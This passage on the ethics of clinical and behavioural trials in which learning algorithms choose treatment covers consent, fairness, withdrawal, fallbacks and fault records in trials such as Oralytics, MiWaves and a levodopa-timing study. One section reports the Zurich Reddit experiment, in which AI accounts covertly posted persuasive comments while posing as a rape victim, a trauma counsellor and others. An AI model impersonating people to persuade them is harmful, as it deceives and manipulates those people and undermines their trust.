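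Learning separately about each person wouldn't solve this, because one person provides too little information. By the formula above, 140 decisions for one person give a standard error of at least 10 seconds, so a loss of 6 seconds would go undetected for the whole trial. This is why the Oralytics team chose to pool data across participants. Before the trial, Trella and colleagues compared the two approaches in twelve simulated scenarios, which differed in how strongly prompts worked and how quickly people tired of them. With the settings they eventually used, pooling gave higher average scores in all twelve, by between 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. In eleven, it also gave a higher score for the participant a quarter of the way up from the bottom, a rough measure of how poor brushers fared.

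The later simulation built from the trial's own data, which Trella and colleagues ran 500 times for each version, put the two almost level:

| | Pooled | Separate for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Average brushing score | 69.7 seconds | 69.4 seconds |
| Participant a quarter of the way up | 43.05 seconds | 43.02 seconds |

The gap in averages is too large to be an accident of the simulation, but it is a third of a second. The gap in the lower row is indistinguishable from zero. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worth it, which is fair as far as average brushing goes. As evidence about fairness the comparison shows very little:

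- The simulator doesn't allow a prompt to make anyone brush worse, so the 12 irritated people in the example above could not exist in it.
- It ranks people by how well they brush, not by age, language, ethnicity or anything else that might mark out a group the policy fails. A group could do worse under pooling while the quarter-way score stayed the same.
- Both versions kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, which limits how differently they could treat anyone.

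The assumption that prompts can't do harm dates back to the pilot, where the model's baseline estimate of a prompt's effect was negative. The team judged this scientifically implausible and set the baseline to zero in the starting guess. With nine people and very noisy data, this was reasonable. But it built the assumption into the simulator, and a test for harm to a minority would need to leave that question open.

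There is firmer evidence from drug dosing that an average can hide an algorithm's failure in one group of patients. Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013), in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, randomised about a thousand patients between two fixed formulas for their starting dose, one of which also used genetic tests. Overall, both formulas kept patients' blood in the target range about 45% of the time. Among Black patients, the genetic formula did worse, at 35% against 44%. Developers had built such formulas mostly from other populations' data, and the genetic variants that matter for warfarin differ between populations. Klein and colleagues point out that most trials of warfarin algorithms have taken place in White and Asian populations.

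These formulas didn't learn during the trial. A pooled learning algorithm could have corrected the mistake, but only if its inputs let it identify the affected patients and enough of them took part. In a trial with few Black participants, it would probably have settled on whatever worked best for the other participants. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar gap for women. They have more adverse drug reactions than men, but few trials look for differences between the sexes.

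MiWaves, the app for reducing cannabis use that Trella and colleagues describe alongside Oralytics, combined pooling with separate learning. Its model gives each person weights made up of a shared part and a personal adjustment. The adjustment starts close to zero, so the person initially gets roughly the group's policy. As that person's data accumulate, their policy can move away from the group's. This protects an unusual person better than full pooling does, but the protection takes time to develop, and MiWaves lasted only 30 days per person.

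Klein and colleagues propose a more direct remedy. Their trial would begin with ordinary equal randomisation, to satisfy regulators, and then enrol and assign patients to learn most about the groups for whom the treatment's effect is least certain. One possible goal is to make the final policy as good as possible for the group that does worst under it. They have tested the design only on synthetic data and on data partly based on real warfarin and COVID-19 patients.

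One difficulty with the proposal is that under-served groups would undergo more of the exploration. Under the Belmont Report's principle of justice, this is acceptable if those groups stand to gain from the results, and the warfarin example suggests they would. It would be much harder to defend if the finished product were too expensive for them.

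## What must participants be told before they agree?

The argument for letting an algorithm explore depends partly on consent. A few useless messages a week are an acceptable burden for someone who knew about them and joined anyway, but less acceptable for someone who thought every message was meant to help. Yet a learning algorithm is harder to describe than a pill, because even the people running the trial don't know exactly what it will do.

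### What the US rules require

The main US consent rules don't mention algorithms. The Common Rule's requirements are in section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The FDA's are in 21 CFR 50, which eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* gives as it stood in June 2026. The two lists share eight basic elements, each of which takes on a more specific meaning when a program picks the treatment:

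| Required information | What it plausibly means when an algorithm chooses |
|---|---|
| Purpose, duration, procedures, and which procedures are experimental | A program makes the choices, how often it does so, and that the program itself is on trial |
| Reasonably foreseeable risks | The worst run of choices that the action limits allow, as well as the side effects of each treatment |
| Expected benefits to the participant or others | Who gains from what the program learns, without implying that it already works |
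| Alternatives | A fixed schedule, or a dose that a doctor sets |
| Confidentiality | Which data the program reads, and which companies handle them |
| Compensation and care for injury (above minimal risk) | Whether the sponsor pays if nobody can prove that the program's choice caused the injury |
| Whom to contact | Someone who can pause the program, at the hours when it acts |
| The right to refuse or stop | How to switch the program off, and what treatment follows |

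The right-hand column is an interpretation, and a review board could accept less. Both sets of rules also require investigators to give other information "when appropriate", including a warning about unforeseeable risks, the consequences of withdrawing, and a promise to pass on significant new findings. All three will nearly always be appropriate when the algorithm learns during the trial.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is compulsory. At a workshop held by OHRP, the HHS office that oversees the Common Rule, the law professor Sara Gerke said it was unclear in some cases whether the rule requires investigators to disclose that they use AI, though she thought they should (*The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI*, 2024). Her doubt makes sense for AI that transcribes interviews or searches for eligible patients. It is hard to extend to an algorithm that chooses treatment, because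 that algorithm is one of the "procedures to be followed" and usually the experimental one.

Unlike the FDA's rules, the Common Rule requires investigators to give the information that a reasonable person would want in order to decide. It also requires them to begin with a short summary of the key information, and they may not merely provide "lists of isolated facts". PRIM&R, a professional association for people who work in research ethics, points out that the rule has no checklist of key information, because what counts as key depends on the study and its participants. The FDA has proposed adopting the same provisions, according to *FDA issues Draft Guidance on Key Information in Informed Consent*, but its rules still lacked them in June 2026. So a company testing an insulin doser with its own money has to meet a looser disclosure standard than a university testing toothbrushing messages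 on a federal grant.

### What a reasonable person would want to know

At least six facts about a treatment algorithm could affect someone's decision to join:

- No clinician chooses each treatment. People who don't know this may assume that somebody is watching their data, and wait for that person to notice a problem.
- The choices are partly random, because that is how the program learns, so it will sometimes pick what looks worse for them.
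- The rule will change while they are in the trial.
- Other people's data affect their treatment, and their data affect other people's.
- Particular people can stop the program, and so can the participant.
- Nobody will be able to explain some of the choices.

The last fact needs care because how much staff can explain varies. In Oralytics, they could recompute the exact probability of sending any message from the four inputs and that week's weights. They couldn't explain why the random draw then went one way or the other, because that was chance. With a large neural network, they might not be able to explain the probability either.

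None of this needs technical language. This is an invented paragraph for a trial designed like Oralytics:

> Twice a day, a computer program will decide whether to send you a message about brushing. Nobody at the clinic approves each decision. The program has no information about whether your mouth is sore. It decides partly by chance, so it will sometimes send a message that is no use to you, or hold back one that might have helped. You will probably get between 20 and 120 messages in ten weeks. Every Sunday, the program updates its rule using everybody's brushing data, including yours, so we can't tell you today what the rule will be. You can stop the messages at any time, and this won't affect your dental care.

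A team could work out the range of 20 to 120 messages before anyone enrols, because it follows from the design. If the probability of a message always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the expected number over 140 decisions lies between 28 and 112. At either extreme, the standard deviation is √(140 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 4.7 messages. Extending the range by two standard deviations at each end gives roughly 19 to 121, whatever the program learns.

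At the OHRP workshop, the psychiatrist and review board chair Benjamin Silverman questioned detailed disclosure, asking whether it is fair to hold AI to a higher standard than doctors, who don't usually tell patients how they reach decisions. He has a point about the details of the model. But a patient can assume that a doctor is trying to pick the best treatment for them, whereas a learning algorithm is also designed to produce knowledge. Investigators already have to explain this second purpose when they assign treatment at random.

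A better objection is that too many facts overwhelm people. The philosopher Reid Blackman raised it at the same workshop, and Jessica Vitak, who studies privacy, suggested giving the information in layers, with a short label for everyone and a code to scan for anyone who wants more. For a treatment algorithm, the six facts belong in the first layer. The reward, the inputs and the limits on exploration can go in the second. Even if few people read it, having to write down the reward for participants will probably make the team think harder about it. Federally funded trials must post one version of their consent form on a public website after recruitment closes, so outsiders can check what participants could have known.

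Presenting information in layers shouldn't become a way of withholding it. *Towards an understanding of the ethics of electronic consent in clinical trials* warns against deciding on participants' behalf what they would want to know. Participants may choose not to read something, but staff should offer everyone at least the essentials.

### What the experts recommend, and whom they had in mind

*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), the August study that Sullivan commented on, is the most recent attempt to find expert agreement. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's views between rounds. The researchers invited 24 people and 14 agreed to take part, among them ophthalmologists, bioethicists, AI specialists and two patient advocates. The panel considered how the seven requirements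 of Emanuel, Wendler and Grady apply to trials of AI that works without a specialist.

Twelve panellists answered open questions in the first round. In the second, ten used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate statements drawn from those answers. Nine statements reached strong agreement, defined as at least 80%, or eight of the ten panellists. Two reached moderate agreement, and the panel split on four. Three of those four concerned whether evaluating AI differs from evaluating any other treatment or test, and the fourth concerned whether to break down cost-effectiveness by population. Thirteen panellists then joined a final online meeting.

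One of the nine agreed statements was that patients should understand that researchers are using their data in a trial and might also use it for other purposes, such as developing drugs. The final recommendation is for consent materials to explain the AI's role in decisions about care and describe any use of the data beyond the trial.

This list is shorter than the six facts above, probably because of the case the panel discussed. That case was a program that checks photographs of young people's eyes for damage from diabetes and refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist. It doesn't choose treatments or try worse ones in order to learn. The panel had little reason to discuss randomness or a changing rule, so their absence from the recommendations isn't evidence that experts think them unimportant. The panel also had only ten raters, so one person changing their mind moves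 a result by ten percentage points.

For an earlier study, *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, some of the same researchers (Youssef, Nichol and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 11 investigators from trials of AI eye screening. The investigators doubted that patients understand how widely their data may be shared. The study left open how to warn people about harm when nobody knows the risks for groups that were scarce in the training data. This problem can also matter for treatment, as in the warfarin trial described in the previous section, where a dosing formula did worse for Black patients. The best available answer is to tell everyone which groups the program had little data on, and that it may work less well for them.

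Neither study included people whose treatment an algorithm had chosen. There seems to be very little research on what those people understand or want, so advice on consent is based mostly on what professionals think patients need.

### Five patients in Jerusalem

Lehmann and colleagues describe in some detail what they told participants in a Parkinson's trial at the Hadassah Medical Center. Many people who take levodopa for years find that each dose wears off before the next is due. The team theorizes that the body adapts to a regular schedule, so varying the schedule might restore the drug's effect.

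The trial had no comparison group, and everyone knew what they were getting. The team screened 40 people and enrolled the five who qualified, three men and two women with an average age of 66. All five had been on a stable regimen of levodopa at least three times a day for at least three months, and their symptoms fluctuated for at least 90 minutes a day. For the first four weeks, they used the app with no change to their treatment. For the next ten weeks, the app chose their dose times at random within windows set for each patient. A coordinator phoned every week, and neurologists examined the patients at weeks 4 and 14.

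All five patients finished, with no significant adverse events, and four used the app every day. On a standard rating scale, where higher scores mean worse disease, the average fell from 42.6 to 38.2. Four patients improved and one stayed the same. Three said they felt minimally better and two noticed no change. The 4.4-point improvement is slightly below the 5 points that doctors usually regard as noticeable, and Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that patients on a placebo often improve by 3 to 7 points.

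They report a p-value of 0.063, the probability of a result at least this strong if the treatment did nothing. This looks too low. If each of the four patients who changed was equally likely to get better or worse, the chance that all four would improve is 1 in 16, or 0.0625. That calculation counts only improvements, but the usual practice is to treat four deteriorations as equally surprising, which doubles the probability to 0.125. Even if all five patients had improved, the usual calculation would have given 0.0625, so the trial could not have reached the conventional threshold of 0.05 whatever the outcome.

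A trial this small can still test whether people will follow an app's schedule, which was one of its aims. But a reasonable person would want to know before agreeing that the trial couldn't show whether the schedule worked.

A study physician handled consent, using documents that the hospital's ethics committee had approved. Patients received written explanations in plain language and a demonstration of the app. The team explained that an algorithm would randomise their dosing within boundaries set by their neurologist, that this was experimental, and that they could leave without affecting their care. Patients kept access to the neurologist, who could override the app. During the trial, the app displayed each dose and let patients look up their own ranges. The team withheld only the random sequence, so that patients wouldn't anticipate it.

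This disclosure is good by the standard of the six facts. Patients knew that a program chose their treatment at random, who had set the limits, and who could overrule it. The rule didn't change or learn from anyone, so there were no updates or pooling to disclose.

The written materials emphasised that the amounts of medication would vary within safe ranges. If the app varied only when patients took it, as Lehmann and colleagues describe in their methods section, the team told patients something untrue. For someone who depends on levodopa, whether the dose or the timing will change is close to the most important fact in the form.

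The other is financial. The senior researcher, Yaron Ilan, founded the company that supplied the algorithm. One of his colleagues consulted for that company and another for the maker of the app. Lehmann and colleagues disclose these ties to readers but don't list them among the topics covered in the consent process. The US elements don't mention conflicts of interest, but the Declaration of Helsinki does, and patients whose own doctors are recruiting them would probably want to know about them.

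### The word "personalised"

In 1982, Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz used the term "therapeutic misconception" for a mistake they had found among patients in psychiatric trials. Many patients thought the researchers had chosen their treatment to suit them, although staff had told them it was assigned at random. Appelbaum, Lidz and Thomas Grisso later interviewed 225 people in 44 trials for *Therapeutic Misconception in Clinical Research* (2004), and about 31% were wrong about how far their treatment was tailored to them.

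In an ordinary randomised trial, the belief "they chose this for me" is false, and staff can correct it. When an algorithm chooses the treatment, the belief may be partly true, which makes it harder to correct. In the Oralytics trial, each participant's messages depended on their own brushing, but the rule linking the two was the same for everyone. "Personalised" would be much more accurate for the ADAPT trial of physical activity, which plans to learn a separate rule for each person.

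Lehmann and colleagues use the word for a schedule that a random number generator produced. Each patient had a different set of windows, but the times within them weren't personal, and the app received no information about symptoms. A patient who thought it did might put up with a terrible afternoon, assuming the long gap was based on her symptoms, when she ought to be phoning the study team. In a drug trial, the misconception can therefore also be a safety problem.

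The simplest remedy is to drop the word "personalised" and say what information the program has. "The app sets your times at random, within limits your doctor chose. It has no information about how you're feeling" is no longer than "a personalised schedule" with its usual explanation, and it is much more useful.

Staff can then check that people have understood. The MRCT Center recommends making this check part of consent for AI trials, though the Common Rule doesn't require it. A good question is "If you have a bad week, will the program detect it?" For the Parkinson's app the answer is no. For Oralytics it is roughly "only if I brush less, and only the following week or so", since the program weighs recent brushing most heavily.

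Many trials of this kind recruit through a phone, which doesn't obviously make the misconception worse. *Towards an understanding of the ethics of electronic consent in clinical trials* points out that meeting a clinician in person can strengthen it, because patients bring their usual trust in doctors to the conversation. But people are used to clicking "agree" on electronic forms without reading them. One proposal is to add interruptions that make people stop and think. Most of the evidence comes from mock trials, though, where nobody is deciding about a real risk.

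### Agreeing to a policy that doesn't exist yet

When someone joins a learning trial, nobody can yet describe the policy that will choose their treatment in week eight. Can people consent to a process with limits when they can't know what policy it will produce?

People already consent to medical care without knowing exactly what will be done. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts that the surgeon will make decisions during it, and a participant in a randomised trial agrees without knowing which drug they will get. Both know the possible treatments, what could go wrong and who is responsible. Knowing these things would seem to be enough when a learning algorithm chooses the treatment. Such consent also satisfies the principle, defended in the electronic consent paper, that consent to a drug trial must be to one particular protocol, because the protocol can fix the learning procedure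 and the limits even though the policy keeps changing.

Agreeing to "a process with limits" could give the team almost unlimited freedom if the limits are too wide for participants to learn anything from them. A fair test is whether the team can use its limits to predict what may happen to the person. In a toothbrushing trial it can, because it can tell participants to expect between 20 and 120 messages. For an insulin doser, a maximum dose predicts very little, so participants need an estimate of how often their blood sugar might fall dangerously, including while the program is still learning. A team that can't give even a rough estimate needs tighter limits or more simulation before it asks anyone to consent.

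An accurate description of the algorithm also depends on when a person joins. In Oralytics, the fifth participant got messages based on a starting guess, while the seventieth got messages chosen by a policy trained on data from dozens of people. The statement "the program has learned from other participants" would be false for the fifth. Telling early joiners that later ones may do better could tempt them to wait, and if everyone waited, the trial could not start. In most trials, the difference will be too small to be worth waiting for, and staff can say so. If the difference is large and treatment can wait, people are entitled to take it into account.

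Once someone has agreed to the process, they don't need to agree again every Sunday. US rules require investigators to promise to pass on "significant new findings" that may affect willingness to continue, but an algorithm's weekly estimates are usually too noisy to qualify, and weekly bulletins would worry or encourage people for no reason. This seems a sensible division:

| What happens | What participants are owed |
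|---|---|
| The policy updates as described in the form | Nothing further |
| The safety monitoring board concludes that one treatment is worse for some participants | The finding, promptly, and a fresh decision about continuing |
| The team wants a new kind of treatment, a new sensor or wider limits | New consent, after the review board approves the change |
| The team wants the data for a different product | A separate request, which they can refuse without leaving the trial |

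The team should settle the triggers for renewed consent when it agrees with the board on what would prompt another review, because a change that is serious enough for the board to reconsider will often be one that participants would want to reconsider too. (A later section covers which changes a team may make during a trial.)

### Does a prompt still work once you've explained it?

A behavioural message may work less well if the recipient knows why it was sent. Explaining the rule can also change behaviour. The Oralytics algorithm's reward function penalised sending messages to people who were already brushing well and had received many messages. Some messages offered gifts, so a participant who understood the penalty and liked the gifts had a small reason to brush badly.

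A complete explanation of the learning rule could therefore spoil the experiment. But the six facts don't include the penalty, and most of them reveal nothing a participant could exploit. The Parkinson's team sensibly explained that the times were random but kept the sequence secret. A prompting trial's team can likewise describe the goal and the role of chance without showing participants their current odds.

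There is some evidence that disclosure weakens prompts less than designers fear. George Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), studied people filling in a form about end-of-life care with one option already selected. Telling them about the preselection and its likely effect did little to change its influence. The study involved a single hypothetical choice, and the effect of disclosure may be different for repeated messages. A team that thinks disclosure will weaken its prompts could test this in a pilot.

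If a team can't explain something to participants, US rules allow a review board to alter or waive consent. The research must involve no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers should tell participants afterwards where appropriate, and an extra condition applies to identifiable data. The FDA adopted much the same exception in December 2023.

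Under the Common Rule, a review board that alters consent may leave out particular elements, but it may not alter the general requirements, including the duty to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know. If a reasonable person would want to know that the messages are partly random, the board can't approve a form that omits this. It would have to waive consent altogether, which is much harder to justify when participants have signed up for an app and are easy to ask.

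### Persuasion without consent on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich relied on the argument from impracticability to run an experiment on people without telling them beforehand. It was not a clinical trial, and it tested persuasion on political and social topics rather than health. But as with a prompting algorithm, software sent people messages designed to influence them.

The study took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there over four months without users' knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* and its summary of the case. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they tailored arguments using only broad social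 and demographic attributes, but their registered plan included telling the AI to use personal information. They also falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify doing so. They also said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it wasn't harmful.

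The US conditions for waiving consent didn't apply in Zurich, but the study would have had trouble meeting at least two of them. One is that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. Labeling each AI comment would have made it a different experiment, but the team could have approached the moderators, who say they gladly help researchers who ask first. Members could then have learned that some comments over the coming months would come from AI, without learning which. The other condition is that the waiver must not harm participants' rights and welfare. The study would have had trouble here because the accounts claimed invented experiences to win the trust of people who had come to talk to other people.

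Consent and human control are also separate protections. A person approved every comment in the experiment, which put it at A2 on the five-level autonomy scale, one level below Oralytics. Yet the Oralytics participants were much better able to protect themselves, because they knew they were in a study. A researcher who approves each message protects people from the harms the researcher recognises, but can't decide for them whether to take part.

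The university's response changed over a few days. Its ethics commission first formally warned the lead researcher but declined to oppose publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings valuable. The university then told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the commission had called the project "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and recommended changes, but that its advice wasn't legally binding. The researchers decided not to publish. Reddit threatened legal action, and the canton's data protection commissioner told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was considering whom to investigate. The commission now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before an experiment begins.

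The forum users' reactions are some evidence of what people want to know, though angry people are the most likely to comment. Much of the discussion was about trust. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still believe they were talking to people. Clinical researchers should expect a similar reaction if patients learn afterwards that a program was choosing their treatment.

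### Leaving the trial but staying in the model

Participants may stop at any time, and the consent form must state this. When someone leaves an ordinary trial, their treatment stops and the researchers collect no more data from them. If an algorithm has already learned from that person's data, the data may continue to affect the treatments it chooses for other participants.

The MRCT Center advises review boards that data incorporated into an algorithm cannot be removed, and that participants should understand this before they join. This is nearly right for large neural networks, because the only certain way to remove the data is to retrain the model without it. It is too strong for a simple model like the one in Oralytics. That algorithm re-estimated its weights every week from the pooled data, so the team could leave out one person's records at the next update.

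Even so, deleting a participant's data wouldn't undo all its effects. In an invented trial, a program estimates a message's benefit as the plain average over five people. Messages add 3 seconds of brushing for four of them and take away 6 seconds for the fifth, so the average is (4 × 3 − 6) ÷ 5 = 1.2 seconds. If the fifth person leaves and the team deletes his data, the estimate becomes 3 seconds. But the other four have already received treatment based on the 1.2 estimate, so their later data still reflect his indirectly.

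Deletion can also harm the people who remain. The fifth person probably left because the messages annoyed him. Without his data, the program calculates a higher probability that messages help, and will send more of them to people like him who stayed. If people who dislike a treatment are the most likely to leave, deleting their data would train the algorithm as if hardly anyone disliked it. Panellists at the OHRP workshop also worried that withdrawals from under-represented groups could make a dataset more biased.

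For these reasons, it is usually better for the trial to keep the data already collected from a participant who withdraws, and the law mostly supports this. The FDA expects sponsors to keep such data, and EU law on medicines trials lets them continue using it. Participants have a stronger interest in controlling uses outside the trial, such as training a commercial product, and a separate question on the consent form can protect that interest. Nichol and colleagues' expert panel agreed that patients should understand such uses, but understanding a use does not give patients the ability to refuse it.

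A clear statement would be: "If you leave, we will stop collecting data from you. We will keep what we already have, and the program will go on using it to make choices for other people in the study." A few people may refuse to join because of the second sentence, and they especially need to read it before deciding.

The form also has to explain what happens to a person's treatment if they leave the trial. Someone who leaves a toothbrushing trial stops getting messages, but someone who leaves a trial of a levodopa app or an insulin doser needs another way to get the right dose that same day. The Common Rule lists "procedures for orderly termination" among the additional information to give when appropriate. For a program that controls a drug, the procedure should be in place before the first dose.

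## How are participants protected when the algorithm errs or fails?

A consent form can warn participants that a treatment algorithm will sometimes choose badly by chance, but it can't protect them from a server crash, a program that gives one participant's treatment to another, or an algorithm whose reward has little to do with their health. For protection from those failures, participants depend on the safeguards the team builds before the trial and the people who monitor it while it runs.

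Trella and colleagues give the goal a name, "algorithm fidelity". They define it as the algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and to keep the data scientifically useful after the trial. (Responsibility is a loose word here, since a program can't have any. It belongs to the people who build and run the program.)

Participants, as well as researchers, have a stake in keeping the data usable, because they put up with useless messages so that somebody can learn from them. In Oralytics, a storage error ruined the data of seven participants, so very little was learned from the ten weeks of exploration they went through.

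Records also matter when someone gets hurt. In one trial of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, step counts sometimes reached the algorithm late, so the software filled the gaps with estimates and overwrote them when the real counts arrived. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, report that nobody could then reconstruct how the algorithm had made its decisions. Losing that record spoils the analysis of a walking app, but after an insulin overdose it would also mean that nobody could tell the patient why the pump delivered the dose.

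### Limits on what the algorithm may do

Oralytics staff checked daily whether anyone had received too many or too few prompts, and were to call the engineers if so. People therefore enforced these limits, and only after the prompts had gone out, which is good enough for a trial about toothbrushing.

A drug needs a limit that blocks an excessive dose before the patient gets it. The limit should run separately from the algorithm, or a single bug could disable both. It also shouldn't rely entirely on the same sensor. Suppose a program may give up to ten units of insulin at a time when blood sugar is high. If the sensor wrongly reads high all night, each dose will be within the limit, but the total could be dangerous. A second cap on the total over several hours, regardless of the sensor reading, would prevent this.

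The equipoise test described earlier determines which doses the limits should allow. Trella and colleagues, in a footnote that mentions drugs, treat this as an ethical question to settle before anyone designs the algorithm. It seems right to start from the doses a doctor would defend, rather than from a full range that an engineer trims until the simulations look safe.

### Rehearsing the trial

Before a trial, a team can run its algorithm on simulated participants built from earlier data. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, by Gazi, Gao and colleagues, describes how the HeartSteps team built simulated participants from a six-week trial in Michigan and used them to choose the algorithm for the next version. But by then the original activity tracker was no longer available, and the new participants had high blood pressure and lived in Seattle.

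No method fully corrects for gaps in the data used to simulate participants. Gazi and colleagues advise building several versions of the simulated population to cover those gaps and keeping the records of people who lost interest in the app. Those records are messy, but they come from the people most likely to be annoyed by an algorithm that intervenes too often, so an algorithm tuned without them will look better than it is.

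A team can also delay the algorithm until it has data to learn from. The ADAPT trial of physical activity plans to enrol 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients and give about half of them the algorithm. Liu and colleagues first require each person to wear a Fitbit for at least eight hours on seven days. Suggestions are then decided by coin toss for a period before the learning algorithm takes over.

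### Fallbacks

A fallback is a procedure, fixed in advance, that takes over when the algorithm or its data fail. Oralytics had an unusually thorough one in the schedule that the algorithm made for each participant every morning. The schedule ran to the end of the person's trial, and the algorithm filled it in like this:

- for that day's two decisions, it used current information;
- for the following two weeks, it assumed that the person kept brushing as they had lately and hadn't opened the app;
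- for everything later, it tossed a fair coin.

The phone stored the schedule and used the old one if the next morning's didn't arrive. If the algorithm couldn't draw up a schedule at all, the software tossed a coin for each decision. If incoming data were malformed, the algorithm stored them but didn't learn from them.

A fallback that decides by coin toss can change how often participants are treated. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), participants got a prompt at 34% of decision points, so a fallback that sends one half the time would send nearly 50% more. The extra prompts won't harm anyone's teeth. For levodopa or insulin, a coin toss would be reckless, and the fallback has to be whatever a careful doctor would prescribe without new data, which is usually the patient's previous regimen.

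### Who gets the alarm

During the trial, the Oralytics software emailed the engineers when it detected certain faults, and staff checked a dashboard daily. Trella and colleagues recommend sorting faults into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience or the usefulness of the data has suffered | Fix at once |
| Yellow | The algorithm can't learn or choose properly | Fix soon |
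| Green | Analysts will need to know about it later | Write it down |

A good fallback lowers some faults from red to yellow, because participants still get a reasonable treatment while engineers work on the problem. Other faults stay red even with a fallback. For example, staff may discover only at the end of a week that a participant got too many messages, and they can't unsend them.

The Oralytics team had little time to build alarms, so they used broad ones, and the engineers spent longer working out what each alarm meant. Staff checked for red faults by hand. MiWaves, a later app for reducing cannabis use, automated this check, and its team also got a daily email summarising the last 14 decisions for each participant.

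The two trials set different thresholds for a red error. According to the error lists that Trella and colleagues published in 2024, Oralytics classified a person's week as red if they received a prompt at all 14 decision points or at none. MiWaves did so if they received a prompt at more than 80% of the week's decision points or at fewer than 20%. The table shows how often each rule would flag one person in one week if the chance of a prompt is the same at every decision point.

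| Chance of a prompt | Oralytics rule | MiWaves rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (working properly) | 1 in 8,000 | 1.3% |
| 0.8 (working properly, at its ceiling) | 4% | 45% |
| 0.95 (the ceiling has failed) | 49% | 97% |

The MiWaves rule detects a failed ceiling almost every time, but it also raises many false alarms about people for whom the algorithm is correctly sending as many prompts as it may. Both teams also checked the probabilities directly, which reveals a failed ceiling sooner. Counting prompts is still useful because it also detects faults between the algorithm and the phone.

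Even if the odds in MiWaves had been 50:50 throughout, chance alone should have set off its weekly rule about six times (122 people × 4 weeks × 1.3%). Yet Trella and colleagues report that neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts. The odds may have differed so much between mornings and evenings that the weekly totals evened out, or the alarm may have been less sensitive than described. A team can test its alarms before a trial by feeding them a deliberately faulty schedule and seeing who gets an email.

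### What broke in Oralytics

Trella and colleagues published a dated table of the faults that affected the algorithm's software:

| Date | Fault | People affected | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Couldn't read its own database | 1 | Coin toss |
| 16–17 November 2023 | Algorithm's server down | 23 each day | Stored schedule |
| 17 November 2023 | Couldn't read its own database | 1 | Coin toss |
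| 25–30 November 2023 | No app data for one person | 1 | Data left out of learning |
| 15–16 December 2023 | No app data for one person | 1 | Data left out of learning |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Algorithm's server down | 24 each day | Stored schedule |
| 21 February 2024 | Couldn't read its own database | 5 | Coin toss |

Together, these come to 109 of about 5,500 person-days, or 2% of the trial. The two outages account for 94 of the 109. Because of the stored schedules, most people affected probably got prompts based on information only a day or two old. The team concluded that the fallbacks were worth the effort, and the record supports that.

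In one of these cases, app data went missing because the algorithm, as more people joined, sent the central server more requests per minute than it would accept, and the server began returning empty replies. A rehearsal with 80 simulated participants would probably have exposed this before enrollment began. Nobody had found the cause of the database failures when Trella and colleagues wrote up the trial.

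This table covers only the algorithm's own software. Gullapalli and colleagues mention another problem when explaining why they left ten participants out of their analysis. Those participants' phones were out of sync with the study's servers, and the participants received messages outside their 70 days. The messages were a minor nuisance, but the participants had agreed to 70 days. The problem also resembles one of the team's own examples of a red fault, failing to recognise that somebody has left the trial.

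The stored schedules may have contributed. A phone that holds weeks of prompts will go on delivering them until something tells it to stop.

### What broke in MiWaves

MiWaves ran from March to May 2024. Its 122 participants were aged 18 to 25, used cannabis at least three times a week, and took part for 30 days each. Twice a day they reported on things like their sleep and cannabis use, and the algorithm then decided whether to send them a suggestion.

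On the first day, staff discovered that some participants were fraudulent and removed them. Nobody thought this ordinary administrative step would affect the software, and nobody updated the algorithm's list of participants. As a result, the algorithm gave one person the treatment it had chosen for another. The engineers fixed this within a day. The mix-up did no harm because the only options were to send a message or not. If the app had been choosing drug doses, this would have been the worst fault in either trial.

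Another fault occurred when a participant crossed into another time zone and missed a report. The central server skipped that decision and returned nothing, and the algorithm then used the wrong time of day, morning or evening, for that person at every later decision. The engineers corrected the time-of-day error within two business days. (The section after next covers corrections during a trial.) They left the skipped decisions as they were, because these made up less than 3% of the total, and excluded them from the data the algorithm learned from.

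MiWaves ran the algorithm and the central server on the same machine, which ran out of memory twice, and both went down each time. The central server was supposed to choose treatments by coin toss if the algorithm failed, but it couldn't do this after crashing itself. Ghosh and colleagues recommend isolating the components from each other, which is standard engineering. For a treatment that matters, the fallback should also work from the patient's own device, as it did in Oralytics, or from a card in the patient's wallet.

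The team responded by adding memory and a new red alarm for low memory. The alarm went off once more before the trial ended, and they added more memory.

### A fault in the wrong class

The blank schedules described earlier may have affected participants more than any other Oralytics fault. Trella and colleagues put this central server fault in the lowest class, green.

Classifying this incident as green is hard to defend under the scheme's own definitions. Green covers events that "do not immediately affect the participant", but these participants got no prompts until the next business day. The incident exactly fits the definition of red, which covers people receiving an unreasonable number of prompts because of communication errors between components.

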